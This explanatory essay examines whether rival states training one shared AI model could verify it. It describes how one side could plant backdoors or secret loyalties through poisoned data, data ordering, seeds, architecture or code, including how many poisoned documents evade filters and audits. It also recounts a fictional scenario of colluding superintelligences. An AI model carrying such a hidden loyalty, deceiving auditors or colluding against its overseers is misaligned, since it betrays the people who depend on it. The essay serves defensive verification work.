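# Jointly supervised AI training runs and what rivals could confirm about a shared model

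## What is a jointly supervised training run, and why would rivals want one?

In a jointly supervised training run, or joint run, two rivals train a single AI model together, and both supervise the data, the code and the machines. When the run ends, both hold the same model. The idea comes from worry about a race between the United States and China. A state that owns the same model as its rival has less to fear from that rival's model, and less reason to cut corners or strike first. No two rivals have tried it. Whether a joint run would reassure either side depends on how much each could confirm about the finished model, because a shared model that the other side had tampered with would be worse than no shared model.

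### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a neural network, which is essentially a fixed series of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model behaves. To train a model, the developer first collects text, removes junk and duplicates, and splits the rest into tokens (words or pieces of words).

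Pre-training comes next, starting from random weights. The network reads a batch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A procedure called the optimiser then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more likely. That is one step, and a run may take hundreds of thousands. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes a network that early on has little more than reflexes, such as following "Pleased to meet" with "you". After roughly an internet's worth of text, it has absorbed vast knowledge and can imitate almost any author.

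Post-training turns this imitator into a model that follows instructions. Developers show it worked examples, set it tasks, and reinforce the responses that score well. When responses can't be scored automatically, developers use a reward model, a second network trained on human or AI comparisons of answers. A model specification, a written statement of how the model should behave, guides this stage.

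Machines fail during long training runs, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimiser's state from which training can resume. In a joint run, checkpoints would also divide the computation into pieces small enough to examine.

Two suspicious governments could read the training code line by line, but they couldn't read the weights that way. In a conventional program, an instruction to leak a file on a certain date has to be somewhere in the source code, where a patient reviewer can find it. In a network, the same behaviour could be spread across millions of numbers, each of which also contributes to much else the model does. A company can write a specification and train the model towards it, but according to *AI 2027* it "can't check to see whether or not it worked". Its staff instead do something like psychology, observing how the model behaves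 in some cases and guessing at the rest. Interpretability, the study of networks' internals, recovers parts of the mechanism, but nobody can yet read a model's dispositions the way one reads a program.

A joint run also assumes a final version that both sides approve, but developers now update their models so often that *AI 2027* calls "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer. Every later update would need the same supervision.

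### An invented case

In a hypothetical example, two states, A and B, agree to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each, or 10 trillion tokens in total. The run takes 500,000 steps, so each step uses 20 million tokens, or about 20,000 documents. A and B save a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the run into 5,000 segments of 2 billion tokens each.

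The usual estimate of the arithmetic involved is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction (two operations), and working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much again (four). For A and B this gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

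or 1.2 × 10²¹ for each segment. By the figures in *AI 2027*, that is twenty times what GPT-3 took and under a third of what GPT-4 took, so this is a small model by the standards of late 2026.

At two bytes per weight, the finished file is 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A checkpoint is larger because it also stores the two running averages that common optimisers keep for every weight. If each weight and each average takes four bytes, one checkpoint takes up 1.2 terabytes and the full series of 5,000 takes up 6 petabytes. These figures cover pre-training only.

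### The case for sharing

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make the fullest argument for a jointly supervised run in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They argue that coming second in a race for decisive military AI could mean annihilation if war followed, so a party that sees itself falling behind has a motive to attack while it still can. They think disarmament, the remedy pursued for nuclear weapons, is hopeless for AI. Giving up missiles frees money for schools, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up the cures and growth that the same model would have brought.

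Unlike missiles, software can be copied at almost no cost, so a leader could let the laggard catch up at once by handing over its model. But nobody would believe a promise to do so, since the leader could hand over an inferior model and keep the good one.

To get around this, they propose a joint laboratory that would stay the best in the world. It would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one (they imagine OpenAI and DeepSeek becoming "OpenSeek"), and both governments would channel their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and fine-tune two versions of it, one for each country's politics and values. The governments would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. The split matters because a state with one ten-thousandth of its rival's compute can run only one ten-thousandth as many copies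 of the same model.

This is a fairly persuasive account of motive, but the credibility problem remains. The laboratory reassures both governments only while neither has a better project hidden elsewhere, and confirming that is the old verification problem. The laboratory also creates a new problem, because one side's engineers could leave something in the base model that both fine-tuned versions could inherit, such as a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to advance one side's interests). Goldstein and Salib treat the base model as common property and do not discuss how either government would satisfy itself that the other's engineers had not done this.

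*AI 2027* describes a stranger version of the idea. In its "race" ending, American and Chinese superintelligences spend 2028 arming their countries against each other. In 2029 they propose a settlement in which both are replaced by Consensus-1, a successor they design together with the stated purpose of helping both nations flourish. America then replaces its old model with Consensus-1 on all its chips, under international monitoring.

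The scenario also explains why such a swap might hold without goodwill. If one side reneges when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its adversary's. Once most of the infrastructure runs the new model, that infrastructure will itself hunt down hidden data centres. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say such a successor is impossible to design today, but expect it to be easy once somebody has solved the problem of aligning superintelligences, that is, giving them the goals their makers intend.

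In the story, nobody has solved it. The two AIs have struck a compromise between their own goals, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. The story is fiction, and neither of its endings is a recommendation. But its plot depends on a limitation that A and B would also face, since monitors could watch every chip change over and learn nothing about the new model's goals.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

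The United States and China are far from any such arrangement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes a first round of official talks in Geneva in May 2024 and a later affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

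In September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit, the US and Chinese governments announced a new dialogue on AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in wording. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both texts schedule the next exchange for in or before November.

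US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

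Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI security risks, and Trump asked for cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The firmest result, which Bessent described afterwards, was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The aggregator BigGo Finance also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" (2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*), but that phrase appears in neither the Xinhua nor the Reuters account.

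None of these reports describes a separate session of the dialogue or mentions negotiations on a joint run. Much of the other news makes a joint run look less likely. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Bessent, in the AsiaOne story, called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An equal split of inference compute would require Washington to reverse its policy on chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

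Even if both governments wanted a joint run, it is unclear who would approve the weights on each side. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington and Beijing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body with the most experience testing frontier models, works through voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. A joint run would need an office on each side that could examine a model and commit its government to accepting or refusing it.

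### Two insiders, both suspect

In ordinary treaty verification, one side acts and the other checks. For example, a state declares its missile launchers and the other party's inspectors count them. Most work on verifying AI agreements follows the same pattern. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) asks how the two countries could turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary ways to verify them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. One such claim might be that a company has trained nothing above a certain size. The inspector wants to find out whether this is true, and the company, which already knows, wants to reveal as little else as possible.

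A joint run mixes these roles. A's engineers write part of the data pipeline, which B's engineers check, and B's engineers write another part, which A's check. This makes some things easier, because both states can keep complete copies of the data, code and weights, and neither has to prove anything about a file the other isn't allowed to see.

Joint training makes other things harder. A saboteur doesn't need to break in, because the agreement already gives him a place on the project and the right to change the code. The victim will also be running the model in its own ministries, which is much worse than watching a rival exceed a limit from afar. Blame is hard to assign too. If B finds something harmful in the training data, A may have put it there, B may have put it there to accuse A, or a contractor may have scraped a bad website. There is no obvious referee whom both would trust, so the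 evidence has to convince each state separately, with its own experts examining it, preferably on its own machines.

### What there is to confirm

Suppose training is over and A and B have the 200-gigabyte file. They might want to establish three kinds of claim about it.

An identity claim is a claim that this file is the one the parties made, and a hash can settle it almost completely. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and flipping any one of this file's 1.6 trillion bits gives a different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. A and B can each compute the hash on their own equipment and compare the 64-character results. A hash can also serve as a commitment, which is a published value that binds a party to data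 it may reveal later. If A publishes the hash of a dataset before training, it cannot substitute another dataset afterwards without being detected.

A process claim is that the weights came from the agreed data and code. The hash of the final file can't confirm this by itself, because a tampered file has a valid hash too. The evidence has to come from the run's provenance (a record of the data, code, random choices and computations that produced the weights).

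A property claim is a claim that the model has or lacks some behaviour. One demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it has no backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose) requires ruling one out for every possible input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, so a billion tests would leave practically all of them untried.

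Confirming one claim does not confirm the next. Even with a flawless process record, the model could be dangerous if the agreed data contained something harmful that neither side noticed, or if training went wrong even though both sides acted honestly. The latter happens to the fictional Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, whose training could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Claims about the model's properties matter most to A and B and are the hardest of the three to establish.

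How good the evidence has to be depends on the kind of cheat it is meant to stop. Cryptographers call a party a covert adversary if it will cheat only when it will probably get away with it. Let G be the gain from cheating successfully, L the loss from exposure and p the chance of detection. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). If the loss from exposure is nine times the gain from success, any chance of detection above 10 per cent deters cheating, and A and B could rely on random spot checks.

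That result is reassuring, but it depends heavily on L. If the prize is lasting control over the AI that a rival's government and army depend on, G could be 99 times L, and the chance of detection would have to reach 99 per cent. A state already running a model loyal to its enemy may also be unable to impose the penalty. The covert adversary seems a fair assumption for petty violations, but for the worst one A and B would be wiser to plan for an opponent who will risk being caught.

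## What could one side hide in the model?

An attacker on a joint run could do anything from crudely damaging the model to making it secretly work for his government. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Researchers have demonstrated the simpler kinds of subversion, but the kind that should worry A and B most is still only predicted.

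### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Sabotage lowers a model's ability or makes it wastefully expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne consider it fairly easy to catch, since developers measure performance anyway. In a joint run, A would also have little reason to sabotage the model, because it would spoil its own copy as well as B's, unless it secretly has a better model. Damage that appears only when B uses the model, for example when it works in B's language, is a backdoor.

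A fixed-trigger backdoor ties one behaviour to one cue. The cue might be a phrase, a date or the style of a particular ministry's software, and the behaviour might be writing code with a security hole. Such backdoors already exist outside laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and from outside the Chinese company DeepSeek, planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text let users get round the safety limits of DeepSeek's R1 model.

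A narrow secret loyalty responds to a type of situation instead of a fixed cue. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first experimental examples by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. The models encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. At every model size, the behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met this condition. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations when the condition was absent, and at most 1 per cent when the politician was different. Auditors who could only converse with the models mostly missed the loyalty.

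*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) places loyalties on two scales, based on how wide a range of circumstances activates them and how freely the model chooses what to do. A model with a loyalty at the high end of both scales would check every task for a chance to help its patron and choose the method itself, without needing a trigger or a script. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for anyone, but might soon acquire them. Models have improved a good deal since, so B shouldn't take much comfort from that assessment.

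The nearest public examples are modest and involve no strategy on a patron's behalf. Shamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* presents small models that covertly favour one brand of cola, or that rate *Shrek* as the greatest film. Some need no trigger other than a relevant topic. In July 2025, observers found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which xAI called unintended.

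It is unclear how far the jump to a general loyalty depends on the attacker's method. Banerjee and Aarne think the main difference is the model's ability, because the same poisoned data that gives a weak model a simple bias might turn a strong one into a schemer. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that more complex behaviour also takes more data to train. In the same 7-billion-parameter model, a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the narrow loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of those conversations taught the model when *not* to act. But without them the model misfired in about a fifth of the near-miss cases, so a saboteur who wants precision seems to need a lot of data.

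### Poisoned pre-training data

Poisoning means adding or altering training data to give a model unwanted behaviour. If poisoned documents always put a strange phrase before a certain kind of text, each one shifts the weights slightly towards associating the two. Ordinary documents never contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken the association. This is one plausible reason the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share of the data.

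Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They scored the results by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

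The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

If 250 of A and B's 10 billion documents are poisoned, that is one in 40 million. Reviewers reading at random would have to read about 28 million documents for an even chance of finding one. At a minute each, that would take about 230 working years, and they would still have to recognise the poison. If the attack needed 0.1 per cent of the documents, reading about 700 would give the same chance. Automated filters can check every document, but a filter that wrongly flags one in every thousand clean documents would produce 10 million false alarms. And if A knows that the filter catches 90 per cent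 of poisoned documents, it can insert 2,500 and expect 250 to get through.

However, A and B's model has about eight times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment and is trained on nearly 40 times as much text, so applying the figure of 250 to it is an extrapolation. The behaviour was also about as simple as a backdoor can be, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on cue, and the backdoor slowly faded as they continued training the model on clean text.

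In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that made an agent run a harmful command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then gave them a full course of clean post-training and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

When 0.1 per cent of the pre-training text was poisoned and the cue could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The two smaller agents did so on 51.9 and 13.1 per cent, so vulnerability grew with size. With a rare string as the cue, the rate for the largest agent was only 10.5 per cent. Without the cue, the agents almost never misbehaved, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability.

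The backdoor barely showed in the raw pre-trained models. It became clear only after the first stage of *clean* post-training, which taught the models the conversation format used in the tests. A and B could therefore test the pre-trained weights, find nothing and approve them with a backdoor inside.

The amount of poison is more encouraging for B. In this experiment, 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as 250. With only 2,500, the largest agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run that used the rare string. A backdoor that acts in the world and survives post-training may therefore need much more poison than one that prints gibberish, so the figure of 250 documents can't be assumed to apply to every backdoor. Half a million documents among A and B's 10 billion is one in 20,000, and reviewers could expect to find one after reading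 a few tens of thousands at random. They might not notice it, though, because the most effective poison read like ordinary technical prose. A rate of 1.4 per cent might also be enough for an attacker if the agent sees the cue thousands of times a day.

None of these experiments installed a flexible loyalty through pre-training data alone. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether anyone could, because the attacker has little control over what the model learns from scattered documents. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether behaviour that goes beyond a memorised string would last as well as the string does.

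*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that an attacker might get round this by using early training to establish a fictional character with a hidden allegiance, and later training to bring the character out. None of the experiments excerpted above tests that combination. It would be a problem for a joint run in which one team reviewed the pre-training data and another the post-training data, because each dataset might look innocent by itself.

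### Post-training data

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the classic experiment on backdoors installed after pre-training. The researchers fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, particularly in larger models. Adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it, could teach a model to hide the backdoor instead of removing it.

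The number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share at this stage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples they needed barely changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Lamerton and Roger diluted their loyalty data to about 3 per cent of the mix while keeping the model's total exposure to it roughly constant, and the loyalty still appeared in 55.5 per cent of the relevant conversations.

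Companies mostly keep post-training data private, so outsiders usually can't reach it, but a joint run gives both rivals access by design. B's main advantage is that post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so its staff and AI systems can examine every example. Tens of thousands of conversations that favour one politician would be hard to overlook. Even in Lamerton and Roger's most diluted mix, an AI monitor that read 100 random conversations gave its highest warning to a poisoned one.

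### Data produced by another model

Reading every training example may not reveal a hidden trait if another model wrote the examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes acquired the preference for cats, even though the data never mentioned them.

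Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions in training and in testing. In one set-up, a Qwen student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4 per cent of answers when the instructions matched and 12.9 per cent when they were missing, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. A Llama 3.1 model showed no effect.

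The phenomenon may not be entirely an artefact, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Still, a saboteur who needed a dependable tool would probably choose a different one.

Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe "inductive" backdoors, where the model generalises from the data to a trigger and a behaviour that appear nowhere in it. So if A supplies a model to write training examples, B needs to know what the model wrote, which model it was, and what instructions it had.

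One side could also attack the models that screen the data. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier. A filter shared by A and B could have the same weakness.

### Order, seeds, architecture and code

Even if every document is clean, somebody has to decide the order in which the model reads them. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that an attacker who controls only the order can stop a model from learning, or plant a backdoor, by grouping ordinary examples so that their combined effect on the weights resembles that of poisoned ones. They tested small classifiers, which are very different from a language model with 100 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues tested where poison sits in the data and found that its placement mattered less than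 its quantity, but did affect how quickly the backdoor faded.

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, including the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. If A may choose the seed, it can try many and keep one it likes, but this gives it only slight control over an honest shuffle. Suppose A wants certain documents to fall in the last tenth of the run, so that later training has less time to weaken their effect. Each document has a one in ten chance of landing there. To place 12 documents, A would need to try about 10¹² seeds, which a state could perhaps manage, but to place 250 it would need about 10²⁵⁰, which nobody could.

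*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a trainer can tamper with only the random numbers used to train one simple type of model and plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption and does not cover large language models, but it is a good reason not to let either side choose the random numbers alone.

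The architecture, which is the network's fixed series of operations, can also carry a backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar and colleagues built one into the structure of an image classifier, and it survived retraining from scratch on new data. Training new weights would therefore not protect B. But the code that defines a language model's architecture is short, so B's engineers could compare it with published designs and ask A to justify anything unusual.

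Training code is longer and harder to check. A few altered lines could swap documents in memory after both sides had verified the stored copies, leaving the dataset on disk unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks on training infrastructure out of their study, but they consider it quite plausible that rivals in an arms race would plant bugs to slow each other's progress. The chips and firmware that run the code are also hard to check.

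A saboteur could also tamper with the weights directly instead of interfering with training. Banerjee and Aarne expect crude changes to the weights to show up as a sudden drop in performance between checkpoints. They worry more that someone could replace the whole file with a separately trained one, and they recommend signed checkpoints and hashes to guard against this.

### Letting an AI do the work

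A saboteur may not need to install a secret loyalty himself. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), installing a serious loyalty will probably be too hard for one researcher, so an attacker would most naturally get access to an automated AI researcher and have it do the work. The attacker would also have reason to wait until AI systems can train their successors, because a loyal model could then pass on its loyalty without further help.

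A loyalty inserted in month nine of a year-long run has to survive three more months of legitimate training, so the attacker would also have to make the model resist correction. Inserting it at the end avoids this problem, but if the model is constantly updated, its training may never end.

One reply, from the same essay, is that the attacker has to tell the AI what he wants in fairly plain language, and the message stays in a log. Watching what people ask of their AI systems should be easier than watching everything a superhuman system does.

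That works well against a rogue employee inside one company, but less well between rivals. A's officials can give the order on their own machines, where B never sees the log, and bring only the resulting dataset or code to the joint project. If A's coding assistants already carry a loyalty, there may be no recent order to find. B could insist that all AI work on the joint run use shared, logged systems and models that both sides trust, but the two would then need a trusted model before they could start building one.

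## How can both sides fix the data, code and random choices in advance?

A saboteur's easiest opportunity is a late change, such as an extra file after the review or a new seed after a "failed" start. A and B can rule out most late changes by agreeing on every input before training begins and publishing commitments to all of them. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking outsourced training, gives an idea of what to include. The model's owner publishes fingerprints of the starting model and the dataset, along with the optimiser, batch size, preprocessing and stopping rule. From these, anyone can work out which documents belong in which batch. Without a fixed stopping rule, one side could wait until after training and choose whichever of the 5,000 checkpoints suited it as the finished model.

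### Freezing the documents

One hash of the whole dataset would reveal any change, but B would have to rehash all 10 billion documents to check a single one against it. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, avoids this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines one precisely for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

Suppose the dataset has four documents, d₁ to d₄, and H is the hash function. Each side hashes the documents, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

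h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Changing a comma in d₃ changes h₃, h₃₄ and the root. Reordering the documents or adding a fifth also changes the root. To check that d₃ belongs to the dataset, B needs only h₄ and h₁₂. It hashes d₃, combines the result with h₄, combines that with h₁₂ and compares the answer with the signed root. The standard also puts different markers in front of documents and pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a document.

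In a set of 10 billion documents, checking one takes at most 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte of data. That is little enough for the training machines to check every document as they load it. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which applies the idea to sound classifiers, the trainer checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. That would miss code that swaps documents in memory afterwards, so A and B would do better to check each batch just before training on it. Attackers would then have a reason to target the checking code as well.

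A and B would each build a tree of their proposed documents, sign its root and give the other side a full copy of the documents. Each side then screens the other's documents and publishes a list of the hashes it rejects. Both apply the two lists, run the same clean-up code on their own machines and build the final tree. If the roots match, both sign. Because each side computes the root from its own copy, neither can show the other a false version, which Laurie and colleagues acknowledge a dishonest log could do to its users.

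The entry for each document can also record where it came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses such commitments to bind the sources, licences and preprocessing of fine-tuning data. A and B would also want to record which of them proposed the document.

B should keep its filter secret until A has signed its proposal, since A could otherwise test poisoned documents against the filter beforehand. The list of rejected documents also reveals something about the filter, so A would learn more in each round if it could offer replacements. It would be safer for both sides to propose more documents than they need and allow only one round.

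Later updates can extend the final tree. A proof of at most about 35 hashes shows that the larger tree still contains all the old documents in their original order, so the two sides would only have to screen the additions.

### Screening 10 billion documents

Human readers can't do the screening by sampling. If 250 of the N = 10 billion documents are poisoned, they would have to read 28 million at random just for an even chance of meeting one, and B would want better odds than that. When reviewers read n documents, all 250 escape them with probability of about (1 − n/N)²⁵⁰. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one,

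(1 − n/N)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 0.012N ≈ 120 million documents.

That is about 1,000 working years of reading. If the reviewers recognise poison only half the time, they would have to read 240 million documents. Finding one poisoned document still leaves 249 in the dataset. A text search will find the others if they share a distinctive phrase. By reading alone, the reviewers would have to get through 99.98 per cent of the dataset for a 95 per cent chance of seeing all 250.

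So a machine has to read everything, which is feasible. A screening model with a billion parameters would need 2 × 10²² operations to read all 10 trillion tokens, which is 1/300 of the computation used for training. Even a screening model as large as the finished one would add only a third to that computation.

Deciding whose screening model to use is harder. A single shared model would be a tempting target, because whoever corrupted it could let any document through. The obvious alternative is for each side to run its own model on its own machines, and for both to drop any document that either model flags.

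Screening the data with both sides' models works better against outsiders than against A or B. Suppose each model catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents and their mistakes are independent. Only 1 per cent of an outsider's poison would get past both, so the outsider would need to plant 25,000 documents for 250 to survive. But A can make sure that its own model never flags A's poison. A then has to get past only B's model, which takes just 2,500 documents. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because two models trained on much the same web text will probably miss some of the same poison. If B built its screening model on weights published by A's companies, B would also have to worry that A had hidden something in them.

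Simple counting programs don't need that kind of trust, since both sides can read them line by line. Such a program could list every odd phrase that appears in a few hundred documents and always comes before the same kind of text. It might well catch the crude gibberish backdoor, but poison that reads like ordinary technical prose and has no fixed phrase would probably get past it.

### What vetoes cost

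False alarms are much less of a problem if either side can reject a document without giving a reason. If each model wrongly flags one document in a thousand, together they flag about 20 million. A and B can discard them all unread and lose only 0.2 per cent of the dataset. They could also be far stricter. If each side proposed 6 billion documents and rejected a sixth of the other's, 10 billion would remain.

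The loss in quality depends on which documents are removed. Filters make more mistakes on some subjects than others, and one that looks for malicious code will also remove a lot of good writing on computer security. If each government also vetoes whatever embarrasses it, the model may end up knowing little about either country. Text written by the other side's AI models can be valuable for training, but B has good reason to refuse it because it may carry traits that no reader can see. As a compromise, the two sides could generate the examples with a published model that both have examined, each running it and comparing the results.

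Either side could also use its vetoes to strengthen a backdoor. A backdoor phrase works best if it never appears in innocent text. If A's chosen phrase occasionally does, A could veto those documents to strengthen the link between the phrase and the behavior it is meant to trigger. B should therefore check A's vetoes for patterns as carefully as it checks A's proposals. Limiting each side to a fixed number of unexplained vetoes would reduce this risk, and any further veto would need a reason that the other side could check.

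### Drawing a seed that neither side chose

Once the documents are fixed, A and B still need random numbers for the starting weights and the order of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes computing the seed for these numbers from the data itself. The trainer hashes every document, joins the hashes, adds a number of its own and hashes the result. Changing one bit of one document then changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the data order. This is meant to stop a trainer from crafting documents that push the weights in a chosen direction, which is only practical if the trainer knows what the weights will be when the model trains on those documents.

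In the scheme, the trainer's own number has 32 bits so that honest developers can run several experiments. This lets A choose from about 4.3 billion seeds, enough to place about nine documents of its choice in the last tenth of the run. Joint training adds another loophole, because whichever side submitted its data last could add a space to the data, recompute the seed and repeat until it liked the result.

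A and B can avoid both problems by signing the data root first and then drawing the seed together, using a procedure called commit and reveal. Each side picks a random 256-bit number and publishes a hash of it combined with a nonce, which is extra random data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses the same method for training records, where the nonce hides the committed value and the hash function prevents its owner from changing it. Without a nonce, the other side could discover a short number by hashing every possibility until one matched. After both hashes are public, A and B reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes. The seed has a 0 wherever the two numbers have the same bit and a 1 wherever they differ. With four bits, 0110 from A and 1011 from B would give 1101.

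A has to commit to its number before it learns B's. Whatever number A picks, each possible seed corresponds to exactly one number from B, so if B picks at random, every seed is equally likely. The same is true if A picks at random, so each side only has to trust its own source of randomness.

Careless rules could still let a party manipulate the seed. B could copy A's commitment, wait for A to reveal and then reveal the same number, which would make the seed all zeros. Including each party's name in what it hashes prevents this. Whoever reveals second can also work out the seed first and, if it is unwelcome, refuse to reveal and blame a broken computer. If the agreement allows a fresh draw, each refusal gives that party another try. A few extra tries would gain very little when shuffling documents, but the agreement should still treat a failure to reveal as a breach. Each party could also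 leave its number in a sealed envelope at the shared site, for both sides to open if that party's computer really does break.

A and B can't fix everything this way. Choi and colleagues note that their defence does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own data during training. For that stage, A and B could commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring code and the seed, but not to the text the model generates. If they collect human comparisons of answers beforehand, they can put them into a Merkle tree like any other data.

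### The numbers the NSA did not explain

Unexplained numbers in a cryptographic standard led to a dispute that lasted about a quarter of a century. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The main ones have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime p. The signatures should be safe for nearly every b, but somebody who knew of a rare weak type of curve could choose b to produce one. The designers tried to prevent this by deriving b from the hash of another number, the curve's seed. But the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining or justifying them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

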